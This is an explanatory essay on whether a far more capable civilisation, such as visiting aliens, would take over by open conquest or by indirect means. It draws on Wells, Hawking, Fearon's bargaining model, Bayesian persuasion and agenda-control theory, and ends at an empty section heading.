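# Why contact with a much more capable civilisation need not look like conquest

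## What the conquest model says, and the case against relying on it

Historians study past contact between civilisations of very unequal power, while astronomers and novelists imagine future contact. In the best-known past cases, Europeans reached the Americas, Australia and the Pacific islands with better weapons and unfamiliar diseases, and within a few generations many of the societies they met had lost their land, their independence and much of their population. The imagined cases mostly concern an extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI). Nobody has yet detected one, so anyone predicting how an ETI would behave has to reason from something else, very often Columbus's arrival in the Americas.

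In the familiar picture of conquest, strangers arrive openly, show that they are stronger, say what they want, and take it by force if the locals refuse. But a party with a large enough advantage, whether kind or not, could get what it wants in many other ways. It could trade, choose allies, control what its neighbours know, secretly influence their politics, or watch unseen until the moment suited it.

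### The terms

One invented example can illustrate all the terms. A port town keeps foreign merchants outside its walls, and the admiral of a foreign fleet wants the gates open.

*Contact* is any effect one civilisation has on another, including effects the weaker one never notices. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, use the word about this broadly and count remote detection alone as contact. If rats from the fleet swim ashore at night and the town falls sick, contact has begun, even if nobody in the town has seen the ships. The *capability gap* is how far one party exceeds the other in knowledge, technology, planning and the power to act. The admiral has charts of the harbour, guns that outrange the walls, and officers who have opened six such ports, while the town has muskets and has never dealt with a fleet.

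The *conquest model* of contact is the view that the stronger party arrives openly, states its demands and enforces them. The town's watchmen hold this view if they watch only for warships. A *direct demand* is an open statement of terms backed by a threat of force, as when the admiral tells the council to open the gates by noon or he will fire. *Indirect influence* means changing what the weaker party does without a direct demand, for example through allies, trade, information or institutions. The admiral sells cheap cloth on credit to shopkeepers outside the walls, and two years later they petition the council to let the foreigners in. *Covert influence* is indirect influence whose source is hidden from those it affects, as when the admiral funds a newspaper that argues for free trade and its readers think it is a local paper.

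A more capable civilisation can open up another society through force, trade or news, but only force leaves that society certain that outsiders were responsible.

### Wells, Hawking and Columbus

The best-known source of the conquest model is H. G. Wells's 1898 novel *The War of the Worlds*. Its Martians live on a planet that is older than Earth and growing cold, and they decide they must take Earth because it is warmer. They land in Surrey, and within days their machines are driving the population of London onto the roads. Early on, the narrator asks readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, and reminds them what humans did to the bison, the dodo and the Tasmanians, whom he says European immigrants wiped out within fifty years. Colonisation did kill most Aboriginal Tasmanians, but they were not wiped out, and their descendants live in Tasmania today. Even with this error, the comparison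 puts English readers of the 1890s, citizens of the strongest empire on Earth, in the position of people whom that empire had nearly destroyed.

The novel fits the conquest model less neatly than its reputation suggests. The Martians never demand anything. When a deputation walks towards the first cylinder under a white flag, hoping to show that humans too are intelligent, the Martians kill them with a heat-ray. The invasion begins years before the landing, with observation and preparation, while astronomers record odd lights and markings on Mars but fail to interpret them. Late in the book, an artilleryman predicts that the Martians will keep some people as pets and train others to hunt the rest. Such a hunter would be an *intermediary*, a member of the weaker society through whom the stronger party acts, knowingly or not. The narrator protests that no human being would do it. "There's men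 who'd do it cheerful," the artilleryman answers. In a 1937 novel, Wells wrote about Mars again, and his characters begin to suspect that Martians are altering human heredity from afar. That book is much less famous, and most people remember the heat-ray instead.

A century later the physicist Stephen Hawking gave the picture its most quoted modern form. In a new television series, he warned that a visit from aliens would turn out much as Columbus's landing did for the Native Americans (Heussner, 2010, *Stephen Hawking*, ABC News). Such aliens might have become "nomads, looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they can reach". He also warned that trying to make contact is "a little too risky" (Centauri Dreams, 2010, *The Enigma of Contact*), and he repeated the comparison with Columbus in a 2016 documentary (National Geographic, 2018). *Why Do We Fear Aliens?* (Klaes, 2010) traces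 the scenario back at least to Wells's Martians and attributes the attention it received to Hawking's fame, since a physicist has no special knowledge of this subject. Jill Tarter, who then directed research at the SETI Institute, which searches for alien signals, told Heussner that there was a "huge range of possibilities" and that Hawking's opinion carried no more authority than anyone else's.

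Hawking (1996), in the public lecture *Life in the Universe*, had already made the comparison with Columbus before the 2010 warning. The lecture also shows more clearly how the conquest model works in an argument. Asking why aliens had apparently not visited Earth, Hawking set aside reports of UFOs on the ground that real visits would be "much more obvious, and probably also, much more unpleasant". The fate of the Native Americans gives some support to the prediction that visits would be unpleasant. It supports the prediction that they would be obvious only if visitors from another star would be as unable, or as little inclined, to hide as Columbus was. Hawking may well have been right about UFOs, and doubting this inference is no evidence that aliens have visited. But we can infer from the lack of an obvious landing that there has been no visit only if we already accept the conquest model.

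### What the model gets right

A good deal of history supports the model. Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, put the collapse of native populations across the Western Hemisphere at up to 90 per cent, and describe the results of European contact in the South Pacific as similarly tragic. They also give examples involving other species. The first people to reach the Americas exterminated most of the large animals there, including mastodons and giant sloths, and Polynesian settlers in New Zealand killed off all 13 species of moa, a giant flightless bird. Their table of such encounters ranges from modern humans and Neanderthals to brown rats and the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, and every encounter listed ended badly for one side.

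That table can't show how often contact ends badly, because Hickman and Boatright filled it with encounters that did. (They also list the Tasmanians among extinct peoples, repeating the novel's error.) They acknowledge that the cell where contact with an ETI belongs is empty, since nobody has ever observed a meeting between two unrelated intelligent species. Centauri Dreams makes the same point, saying that for encounters with entirely different beings "we have no template". They also note that every case comes from Earth, where life may be unusually aggressive, and that every case involved physical contact, while most researchers expect a first contact by radio. Some scholars, including the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, object to the historical analogies themselves.

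Pessimists also have an explanation for why contact might turn violent. In the blog post *Aliens*, Turchin, who studies long-run patterns in history, observes that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have been much more likely to end in atrocity and genocide than wars between similar ones. Most people are reluctant to kill other people, but less so when they can persuade themselves that the enemy is not really human. An ETI would not need to persuade itself, because we really would be a different kind of being. Turchin also doubts that moral progress would protect us. Visitors who held all life sacred might find human poverty intolerable and impose a redistribution of income on the whole planet, or decide that Earth could sustain only 500 million people.

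These cases are evidence about how unequal contact ends, but they give much less support to the conquest model's other claim, about how such contact proceeds. The moa were never offered terms of surrender. In the Americas, according to Turchin, the first harm came from germs, which nobody had sent and which people could not stop by surrendering. Conquest and enslavement followed, and then the survivors converted to Christianity and, in most cases, lost their languages, so one culture more or less replaced another even where the people lived. Soldiers did only part of this and could not have done it all. Even the Spanish campaigns of 1519 to 1533, the standard examples of open force, depended heavily on local allies. So one can share Hawking's fear about the outcome and still reject the assumption that everyone would see it coming.

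### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the case against relying on the conquest model runs like this:

1. A party has goals, and a landing with demands is one means to them among many.
2. Greater capability adds new means and improves the old ones.
3. The weaker party can picture only some of these means.
4. So forecasts and defences built on the conquest model alone will miss much.

Step 1 is close to a truism, but the number of available means depends on the goal. A ruler who wants other rulers to witness a submission needs a public submission, and cheap cloth cannot replace it. Other kinds of goals can be reached in more ways. Klaes argues that a spacefaring society would find vast resources in asteroids and comets, so living by raiding inhabited planets makes less sense than Hawking supposed. If an ETI still wanted something from humans, it would presumably be something that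 living humans have or do, such as knowledge or cooperation, which can be bought or coaxed out of people as well as extorted. Turchin, replying to a reader who thought Earth had nothing aliens would want, suggested that the planet itself is "prime real estate" for carbon-based life. A party that wants the land and has no use for the inhabitants has fewer reasons to offer them cloth or newspapers. Wells's Martians are in roughly that position, although they also feed on human blood.

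The wider capability gap in step 2 helps the stronger party use force as well as indirect methods. It improves that party's persuasion, concealment and forecasts of how its neighbours will react, but it also improves its weapons, which people who like the argument tend to overlook. Baum and colleagues think that humans would almost certainly lose a fight with an ETI, and that contact would probably go however the ETI wished. If they are right, a very large gap makes every method easy, including force, and the choice depends on what the stronger party wants and whether it minds the damage, so step 2 gives no reason to expect indirect methods.

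The novel offers a good illustration of step 3, though only an illustration. After escaping from the heat-ray, the narrator goes home and reassures his wife over dinner that the Martians can scarcely crawl and will never get out of their pit. He reasons that gravity on Earth is three times what it is on Mars, so a Martian here weighs three times as much with no more muscle to carry it. The same argument appears in the next day's newspapers. The physics is right, but besides the extra oxygen in Earth's air, everyone has overlooked that beings clever enough to cross space can build machines to walk for them. Wells compares the narrator to a dodo in its nest, planning to peck the newly arrived sailors to death in the morning.

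Step 3 is also the easiest to abuse. Someone who believes that a stronger party has means beyond human imagining can attribute any event to them, so no observation can count against the belief. The step supports only the claim that any list of the stronger party's options is probably incomplete. It doesn't identify the missing options, so nobody can plan a defence against them. The argument is therefore useful mostly for drawing attention to methods that the weaker party can imagine but overlooks because it is watching only for an invasion.

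That leaves the inference to step 4, which is weaker than it looks. Let *p* be the probability that contact, if it happens, takes some form other than conquest. A lookout that can detect only landings will miss a fraction *p* of the cases. Steps 1 to 3 establish only that *p* is greater than zero. If *p* were one in a million, the conquest model would be a good basis for planning and step 4 would be false. To show that the lookout would miss *much*, we need some reason to think that a stronger party would use the other means a fair part of the time. One time in five would be enough, if the harm were comparable.

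### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The gap in step 4 is a reason to keep three claims apart, each bolder than the one before:

- Other forms of contact are possible (*p* is greater than zero).
- Other forms of contact can work as well as force, meaning that for at least some goals a party using them would get as much of what it wants at no greater cost.
- Other forms of contact are more likely than force (*p* is greater than one half).

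None of these claims implies the next. An admiral who could open a port by selling cheap cloth for two years may fire the guns anyway, because the government at home won't wait that long. An admiral under orders never to bombard a town will sell cloth even where guns would work better, so the third claim could be true when the second is false. Step 4 requires more than the first claim but less than the third. The second supports it only to the extent that parties choose what works.

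In conversation, people can easily go from saying that something is possible to saying how likely it is. Ian O'Neill, a producer at Discovery News, told Heussner that talk about the character of aliens was all speculation, and then gave "an equal chance" of meeting a friendly race. The speculation supports the possibility of friendly aliens, but there is no evidence for the odds he gave.

Bargaining theory, arguments about motives and scenario studies can establish the first claim. They can also give reasons for or against the other two, but they contain no observations of a stronger party making its choice. Historical cases and experiments on steering people's decisions are mainly relevant to the second claim. Counts of covert interference in other countries' politics are relevant to the third, at least for human governments.

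## How a stronger party can get its way without making demands

Political scientists have long argued that threats are only one form of power, and three mathematical models show how a party might use some of the others. Each model proves that a particular result is possible under certain assumptions about what people want and know.

### Kinds of power

The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of power. The most visible is winning a decision, as when the port's council votes on whether the gates should be open and the admiral's side prevails through argument, bribes or threats. The second is setting the agenda so that a dispute never reaches a vote. If the council's clerk is a friend of the admiral, he can keep complaints about foreign merchants from the council for years. The third is shaping what people want. Townspeople who grew up wearing foreign cloth may think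 open gates are normal for a port, in which case the admiral has no opposition to outvote or keep off the agenda.

This last kind of power is hard to tell apart from ordinary agreement. The townspeople may just like the cloth, or they may resent the foreigners and say so only at home, as subordinate people often do. A quiet town is therefore poor evidence either way about whether someone has shaped its wishes.

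Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, complain that their colleagues study mostly one form of power, in which a state uses its material resources to make another do what it would rather not. They sort power by two questions. Does it work through what existing parties do to one another, or through the relations that make them the kind of parties they are? And is the connection between them direct or diffuse? The answers give four types, illustrated here with the port:

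| | Direct connection | Diffuse connection |
|---|---|---|
| **Through what parties do to one another** | *Compulsory power*: the admiral threatens to shell the town | *Institutional power*: the admiral helps write harbour rules that favour large foreign ships for decades |
| **Through what makes them the parties they are** | *Structural power*: shopkeepers become debtors of the foreign merchants, with a debtor's interests | *Productive power*: people start sorting ports into "modern" and "backward", and the council is ashamed to run a backward one |

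Barnett and Duvall distinguish several types of power, and direct demands are only one form of the type they call compulsory. That type also includes activists shaming a company into changing its practices, and effects that the powerful party never intended.

The means a party can deliberately choose to get its way are mostly in the table's top row, and the three models deal with those. An admiral can lend money and found schools, but can't simply decide what the town will be ashamed of in thirty years. Barnett and Duvall describe structural and productive power, the two kinds in the bottom row, as working through social processes that no particular actor controls.

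### Settling instead of fighting

War costs both sides something, so why don't they agree on the likely result in advance and save the expense? Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a simple model around this puzzle. Suppose the port's trade is worth 100, and the admiral and the town can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The admiral would win with probability 0.9, and the war would cost the admiral 10 and the town 20. On average, war is then worth:

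- to the admiral, 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80
- to the town, 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10

The admiral prefers any settlement that brings in more than 80. The town prefers any settlement to war, even one that leaves it with 0, because war would leave it with −10. The *bargaining range*, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, therefore runs from 80 to 100 for the admiral. If the town had other money to hand over, it would pay up to 110 to avoid the war. The range would then be 30 wide, which equals the war's total cost to the two sides.

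The result needs three assumptions. Both sides must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. The prize must also be divisible. Fearon thinks this last requirement is rarely a serious obstacle, since rulers can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

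Nothing so far favours indirect influence over a direct demand. If the admiral and the town both know all these numbers, the admiral can demand the whole 100 and the town will hand it over. Even the purchase of Louisiana had a threat in the background, since talk in the US Senate of military action apparently made Napoleon keener to sell. Fearon's result counts against the fighting in the conquest model, but not against the demand. The case for indirect influence therefore has to start from how demands go wrong.

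One way war can start is for the admiral to misjudge the town. Suppose some towns are stubborn, and count the harm of war as only 5. A stubborn town expects 10 − 5 = 5 from fighting, so it will give up at most 95. The admiral can't tell which kind of town this is, and asking won't help, because every town would claim to be stubborn. Either kind would accept a demand for 95. An ordinary town would also accept a demand for 100, but a stubborn one would fight, and the war would be worth only 80 to the admiral. If the chance of a stubborn town is *q*, the larger demand is worth 100 − 20*q* on average, which is more than 95 whenever *q* is below one in four. So a rational admiral will accept a risk of war of almost one in four to gain an extra 5.

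Greater strength can make this worse. If war cost the admiral nothing, fighting a stubborn town would be worth 90, and the larger demand would be the better bet at any risk below one in two. Fearon proves a general version: once war is cheap enough for the side making the demand, its best demand carries some risk of war. (The weaker side must have some chance of winning. A town certain to lose would have no reason to fight over the trade.)

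Fearon's example of this kind of misjudgement is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Russia turned down repeated offers of compromise because its leaders thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan had no good way to correct them, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

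A demand can also fail because the stronger side can't make a believable promise. Say the port yields 1 a year, and each year counts for 90 per cent of the year before, so that the port is worth 10 if held for ever. This year a war would be an even fight, but from next year the admiral would win nine times out of ten. Nobody can hold the admiral to a promise about later years, so the most the admiral can offer the town now is all of this year's yield, which is worth 1. If the town fights now, it has an even chance of winning 10, which is worth 5 before the cost of the war. So it will fight if the war costs it less than 4, even though some lasting division of the port would be better for both sides. Fearon suggests that something similar helped cause the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use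 them to press for more.

Giving in can also invite harsher demands, because it reveals weakness. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon, 2007) analyses this problem for governments facing rebels. If a government can't promise not to worsen its terms after a group accepts them, even weak groups have reason to keep fighting.

These failures give a strong party some reason to avoid demands. Selling cloth on credit for two years doesn't require the town to reveal its breaking point all at once. In the example with the growing fleet, the town fights only because it sees the change coming, so an admiral who expects to be far stronger next year has a reason to keep the ships out of sight until then. The admiral can settle by open bargaining only by knowing roughly what the town would fight for and being able to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. A large capability gap may make it easier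 to learn what the town would fight for, but it makes the promise harder to believe.

The same model also contains the most serious difficulty for anyone who expects a vastly superior party to prefer peaceful means. Let the admiral's chance of winning rise towards certainty and the cost of war fall towards zero:

| Chance of winning | Cost of war to the admiral | Value of war to the admiral | Most the admiral can gain by settling instead |
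|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row the admiral has no reason to settle. The town would still lose 20 in a war, but an admiral who cares only about the trade will ignore that loss.

The admiral again has a reason to settle if fighting would destroy part of what the admiral wants. Suppose shelling the port would ruin 30 per cent of its trade by drowning pilots, burning warehouses and driving away customers. Then even if victory is certain and the fleet loses nothing, winning is worth only 70, and the bargaining range runs from 70 to 100. The (size of the) loss depends on the admiral's goal. An admiral who wants to trade with the townspeople loses a lot by shooting them, but one who wants an empty bay for a naval base, like Turchin's aliens who want real estate, loses nothing and may prefer war to any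 settlement that leaves the people where they are.

Fearon also measures the costs of war against the value of the prize. The commander of a fleet that could take the town in an afternoon might still want the port too little to attack. Writers on contact disagree on which of these cases would be typical, and therefore on whether the costs of war would always be lower for a far stronger party.

### Persuading without lying

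*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a party whose only power is to decide what gets investigated. It can't threaten, pay or lie.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both start out believing there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of any investigation. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

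Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor investigates completely, the judge convicts the 30 guilty ones. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge correctly concludes that each flagged defendant has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and convicts. The other 40 are certainly innocent and go free. The test raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60 per cent, although the prosecutor has said nothing false and the judge has made no mistake in reasoning.

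A rational judge's estimate of the probability of guilt can't rise on average. Here the judge ends up at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which still averages 30 per cent. The prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit. A defendant who seems 30 per cent likely to be guilty goes free, as does one known to be innocent, so the prosecutor loses nothing by clearing 40 people. Clearing them raises the judge's estimate for the other 60 to 50 per cent, which is enough to convict.

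No test can produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people convicted must be guilty and only 30 people are. If the judge insisted on 90 per cent certainty, no test could produce more than about 33 convictions, hardly more than the 30 from a complete investigation. This kind of persuasion works best on people who act on weak evidence.

The judge is no worse off than with no investigation. Acquitting everyone gets 30 cases in 100 wrong, and so does following the test, which convicts 30 innocent people. A complete investigation would have got every case right. The prosecutor has kept the entire benefit of the new information, and a judge who compared the results only with having no investigation would see no reason to complain.

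The admiral could do much the same in the port. Say the council thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that foreign trade would be good for the town, and will open the gates if that rises to 50 per cent. The admiral pays for a trial season in one district and publishes all the results. The trial is short and takes place after a good harvest, so it will succeed if trade is good for the town, and quite often even if it isn't. The council can know all this and still be right to open the gates after a success.

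The admiral has to know the council's threshold, because the best test fails if the threshold is even slightly higher than the admiral thinks. If the judge's threshold were 51 per cent instead of 50, a flag would not persuade the judge and nobody would be convicted, whereas an honest and complete investigation would have brought some convictions. A cautious prosecutor could flag only 20 innocent people along with all the guilty ones, so that a flag meant a 60 per cent chance of guilt, and settle for 50 convictions.

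The sender must also control the supply of information. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an unexpected witness could upset the prosecutor's plan. An independent witness who testifies in every case and is right only six times in ten would be enough. When the test flags a defendant but the witness supports the defence, the chance of guilt falls to 40 per cent and the judge acquits, so convictions fall from 60 to 30. If the prosecutor knows in advance that the witness is coming, the cautious test still secures 50. A rival who could investigate every case fully and publish the findings would limit convictions to the 30 guilty defendants, whatever the prosecutor did.

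The model also assumes that the sender can't hide or alter a result once it is in, which is reasonable for a prosecutor under a legal duty or a drug company that has registered its trial in advance. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In its example, a central bank releases, with some probability, whatever message the country's leader wants, and the firms that read the message can't tell whether it is genuine. Suppose the judge in the courtroom example similarly suspects that the laboratory sometimes reports "guilty" on the prosecutor's orders. The prosecutor can compensate by designing a stricter test, and can still get 60 convictions as long as the judge thinks there is at least a four-sevenths chance (about 57 per cent) that a report is genuine. Below that level, a "guilty" report no longer convinces the judge, and convictions drop to zero.

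So an audience only has to trust a sender a little more than half the time, but a visitor from another civilisation might find even that hard to arrange. Its neighbours would have no court to hold it to its word and might have no way to check its results. It could borrow the credibility of a local institution, as the admiral does by secretly funding a newspaper. That is covert influence, and the ceiling of 60 no longer applies, because readers who think the paper is independent will believe its good news about foreign trade every time, though they may eventually notice that it never prints bad news about it.

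A partly informative test is not always the best choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobby group that funds research to influence an honest politician, who picks a policy from a continuous scale instead of choosing yes or no. In that model, the group does best by funding either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely its wishes follow the facts that the politician cares about. They suggest that where industries profit from slanted studies, the officials may not be fully rational, or the industry may be able to distort the results afterwards. Experiments are needed to find out how closely real audiences resemble the judge.

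### Choosing the order of the votes

A party that can neither threaten a council nor mislead it may still get its way if it decides what the council votes on, and when. Suppose the port's council has three members and three options: keep the gates shut, let foreigners in on market days, or open the gates completely. They rank the options like this:

- The priest wants the gates shut, and would rather have market days than open gates.
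- The merchant likes market days best, then open gates, and least of all shut gates.
- The treasurer wants open gates and the customs revenue they would bring. Market days would bring foreigners and no revenue, so the treasurer ranks them last, below shut gates.

When the options are compared in pairs, shut gates beat market days by two votes to one, market days beat open gates, and open gates beat shut gates. Every option loses to another, so the majority has no favourite. This pattern is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. The clerk who arranges the votes can exploit it by choosing which two options to put to the vote first, then putting the winner against the third.

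| First vote | The winner then faces | Result if members simply vote for the option they like better | Result if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut gates or market days | Open gates | Open gates | Market days |
| Market days or open gates | Shut gates | Shut gates | Open gates |
| Open gates or shut gates | Market days | Market days | Shut gates |

If the members simply vote for the option they prefer in each vote, the one that enters last always wins, so the clerk can produce any of the three results. Thinking ahead changes the outcome of each order. In the first row, the members can foresee that shut gates would lose to open gates in the second vote, while market days would win. Their first vote is therefore a choice between open gates and market days, and the priest votes against shut gates, his favourite, to avoid open gates. The clerk can still produce any of the three results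 by choosing a different order.

The clerk needs to know whether the council's members vote simply or think ahead. A clerk who works for the admiral and wants open gates should use the first order if they vote simply and the second if they think ahead. Using the first order on members who think ahead leads to market days. Using the second on members who vote simply keeps the gates shut, which is the one result the admiral wants to avoid.

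Real decisions often involve several matters at once, such as tolls, opening hours and who may own a warehouse, and majority voting then normally produces cycles. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) found that someone who controls the agenda in such a setting can reach any result through a series of majority votes, if the voters don't look ahead. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended this to a much wider range of preferences and showed that an agenda can even lead to policies that are worse for everyone than some available alternative.

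For a long time theorists thought that voters who look ahead would keep this power within bounds. They do, if the agenda setter has to announce the whole sequence of proposals at the start. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the last result, and much of the protection vanishes. In their example there are four policies, W, X, Y and Z. Z is the policy now in force, and the setter likes W best, then X, then Y, and Z least. Three voters rank them from best to worst:

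- Voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- Voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

All three voters prefer Z to W. Yet the setter gets W in three rounds of voting by proposing Y, then X, then W, each of which passes.

Working backwards from the last round shows why. In that round the vote is between W and X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W. In the second round the vote is between X and Y. If the voters reject X, the setter will propose it again in the last round and it will pass. Rejecting X therefore leads to X and accepting it leads to W, so voters 1 and 3 accept. In the first round, rejecting Y leads to X two votes later and accepting it leads to W, so voters 1 and 3 accept again. All three voters would do better if they agreed to reject every proposal and keep Z. But if Z were still in place in the last round, the setter would propose Y, and voters 2 and 3 would break the agreement by accepting it.

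Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favourite policy if for every other policy there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, and adding side payments to any decision makes it hold. Under simple majority rule with side payments, three rounds are enough, and the setter ends up paying nobody. So an admiral's clerk who can't win on a single question has reason to bundle it with others.

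But the power has limits. The setter needs a deadline, because control of the agenda is much weaker if members can keep reopening the matter indefinitely. A member with a veto can also block the sequence of votes. And some councils have no cycle to exploit. If the treasurer ranked market days second instead of last, all three members' views would fit on one scale from shut to open. Market days would then beat both of the other options, so it would win under any order of votes that included all three. A clerk who could leave market days off the list would still get open gates, by two votes to one. Keeping an option from being voted on is the kind of agenda-setting that Lukes describes.

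In any of these cases the clerk has to know how the members rank the options. Few people announce their second and third choices, but someone inside the group can often find them out. Plott and Levine became interested in agenda influence when their flying club had to choose which aircraft to buy (*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, 1978). Opinions in the club were strong and divided, and the two of them had both preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

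An outsider has to work through someone who already sets the agenda. American companies spend heavily on election campaigns, although studies of recorded votes have found that donations don't reliably change how politicians vote. Alexander Fouirnaies, a public policy researcher at the University of Chicago, says the companies are buying access to the few legislators who set the agenda, because "everything of influence happens well before the vote" (Mordfin, 2017, *Research shows how industry spends to influence the legislative agenda*).

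## Whether a far stronger party would bother with indirect means

Selling cloth on credit, running a trial season and planting a friendly clerk on the council all take time and a good knowledge of the town. An admiral who could take the port in an afternoon without losing a man might see no point in doing any of this. In the bargaining model, the gain from settling shrank to nothing as the stronger side became certain to win without losses, and a party that can cross interstellar space may be as close to that position as anyone could get.

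### If force costs nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised this objection while arguing that UFOs are not alien craft. He argued that beings that had travelled between stars would probably have become far more intelligent than humans long ago, and that known physics already allows for spying robots the size of bacteria. If such visitors wanted to hide, they would succeed. If they wanted to help and did not mind being seen, humans would no longer be dying of cancer. If they wanted neither to hide nor to help, they would have taken the Solar System apart for its matter and energy. Visitors who felt free to shape human opinion could rewrite people's brains directly, so they would have no use for rumours or displays. In 2023 Yudkowsky bet $150,000 against $1,000 on this view of UFOs. At those odds, the bet is worth making only for someone who puts the chance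 of being wrong below about 0.7 per cent.

The objection works best against visitors who hide most of the time and occasionally fly about in large, visible craft. It doesn't rule out complete hiding, since Yudkowsky grants that visitors who tried to hide would succeed. It also doesn't support the conquest model, because a party that can dismantle planets doesn't need the other side to hand anything over or stop resisting, and so has no reason to make demands.

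Secretly rewriting brains would itself be covert influence, so this part of the objection counts only against more familiar forms, such as influence through merchants, newspapers and friendly clerks. Those are useful to parties that can't alter other people's brains directly.

Yudkowsky's three cases also assume that each visitor has one overriding aim. A biologist watching birds from a hide wants to stay out of sight but may come out to stop a fire. In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Magnus Vinding suggests that visitors who came to study humans might likewise step in occasionally to stop them destroying themselves, since the visitors could learn more from a civilisation that survives.

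### Earning deference by keeping quiet

In the essay *UFOs*, the economist Robin Hanson looks for a goal that would give alien visitors a reason to stay half-hidden. He supposes that their civilisation forbids anyone to colonise and remake the galaxy on a large scale, which would explain why the sky looks untouched. He also supposes that they want humans to obey the same rule but are reluctant to kill or enslave them, since otherwise they would already have done so.

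Social animals tend to copy those at the top of their status hierarchy, so the visitors plan to put themselves at the top of the human one. They stay nearby for a long time, give brief glimpses of astonishing abilities and harm nobody. People eventually work out the visitors' rule and adopt it.

The envoys keep silent because talk invites questions about their history, habits and plans, and "many of us would surely hate some of their answers". Declining to answer a particular question would show people that the answer was bad news. Saying nothing is safer, and a distant government that doesn't trust its envoys to improvise can approve silence in advance.

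In *Would UFO Aliens Be Our Gods?*, Hanson describes how people could come to obey aliens who demanded nothing. Employees gossip about what the chief executive wants, then claim to have wanted it all along, as courtiers do with kings. If everyone agreed that silent aliens were overhead, people might treat them the same way. Hanson also cites polls as a sign that people already give such visitors high status. Of those who responded, 81 per cent thought a small nation should feel insulted if the United States ignored its request for a meeting, but only 36.6 per cent thought humans should feel insulted if UFO aliens refused to talk for another century. The respondents may have expected less courtesy from aliens because humans have no diplomatic relations with them and they may not exist.

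Influence through imitation would be indirect but not covert, since people would know whom they were copying. It also gives a very strong party a reason not to use force, which can compel obedience but not admiration. Rewriting brains could produce admiration, though, so Hanson must also assume that the visitors value something about humans that their interference would spoil.

Yudkowsky replies that anyone seeking status could find much better ways to get it than disreputable UFO stories. He seems right about the results so far, because the plan works only once people agree that the craft are real, and after decades of sightings they don't. Hanson offers the story only as "not crazy", and built it to fit the reports. He made the visitors silent and elusive because the reported UFOs are, so the match is no further evidence for the story.

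### Learning what happens when nobody interferes

Vinding thinks the most likely single motive for a visit is to learn how life on Earth evolves, including what becomes of human civilisation. If planets with life are rare, an observer could learn a lot from each one. An expanding civilisation may also expect to meet others like itself one day, and could prepare by studying younger ones. Vinding argues that even if it ran simulations, observing real cases would make them more accurate.

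Social scientists and field biologists know that they risk changing the result if they interfere with what they are studying. Vinding therefore gives a 75 per cent chance that visitors who came to do research would not be clearly visible. They might still leave occasional traces, by accident or to test how humans react.

William Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, reaches a similar view by asking what almost any advanced civilisation would need. Whatever else it wanted, it would want to survive and gather resources. Carrying metals between stars is harder than mining them at home, but information weighs almost nothing, and a civilisation would find some even on a backward planet. A Swiss engineer invented Velcro after burdock seeds stuck to his socks, and a civilisation from a planet without hooked seeds might never have thought of it. The planet would also keep producing new information.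 Jane Goodall's study of chimpanzees lasted 60 years, and Lane suggests that two thousand years of watching Earth might seem short to a very old civilisation.

Lane's visitors also hide because they are afraid. No civilisation can be sure that a stronger one isn't within reach, and anybody who learns its location might reveal it, even by accident. Lane imagines the visitors' leaders divided into Defenders, who care about survival, and Explorers, who care about knowledge. The two groups disagree about many things, but both want to watch in secret.

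Lane expects the watchers to destroy a civilisation once the danger it poses outweighs the value of studying it, and thinks that rapid progress in AI could bring humans to that point sooner. The watchers would then have used force after all, though without making a demand, and their long restraint would not have been a sign of goodwill.

In the bargaining model, the admiral lost nothing by making a demand that the other side was sure to accept. The information motive gives the visitors a reason to avoid such a demand. If they want to know what humans do when left alone, an open demand would ruin the study even if everyone obeyed without a fight. Better weapons wouldn't prevent that, but the motive could fade as the capability gap widens if the visitors eventually became able to predict, without watching, what humans would do.

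### Counting only the planets with someone left to ask

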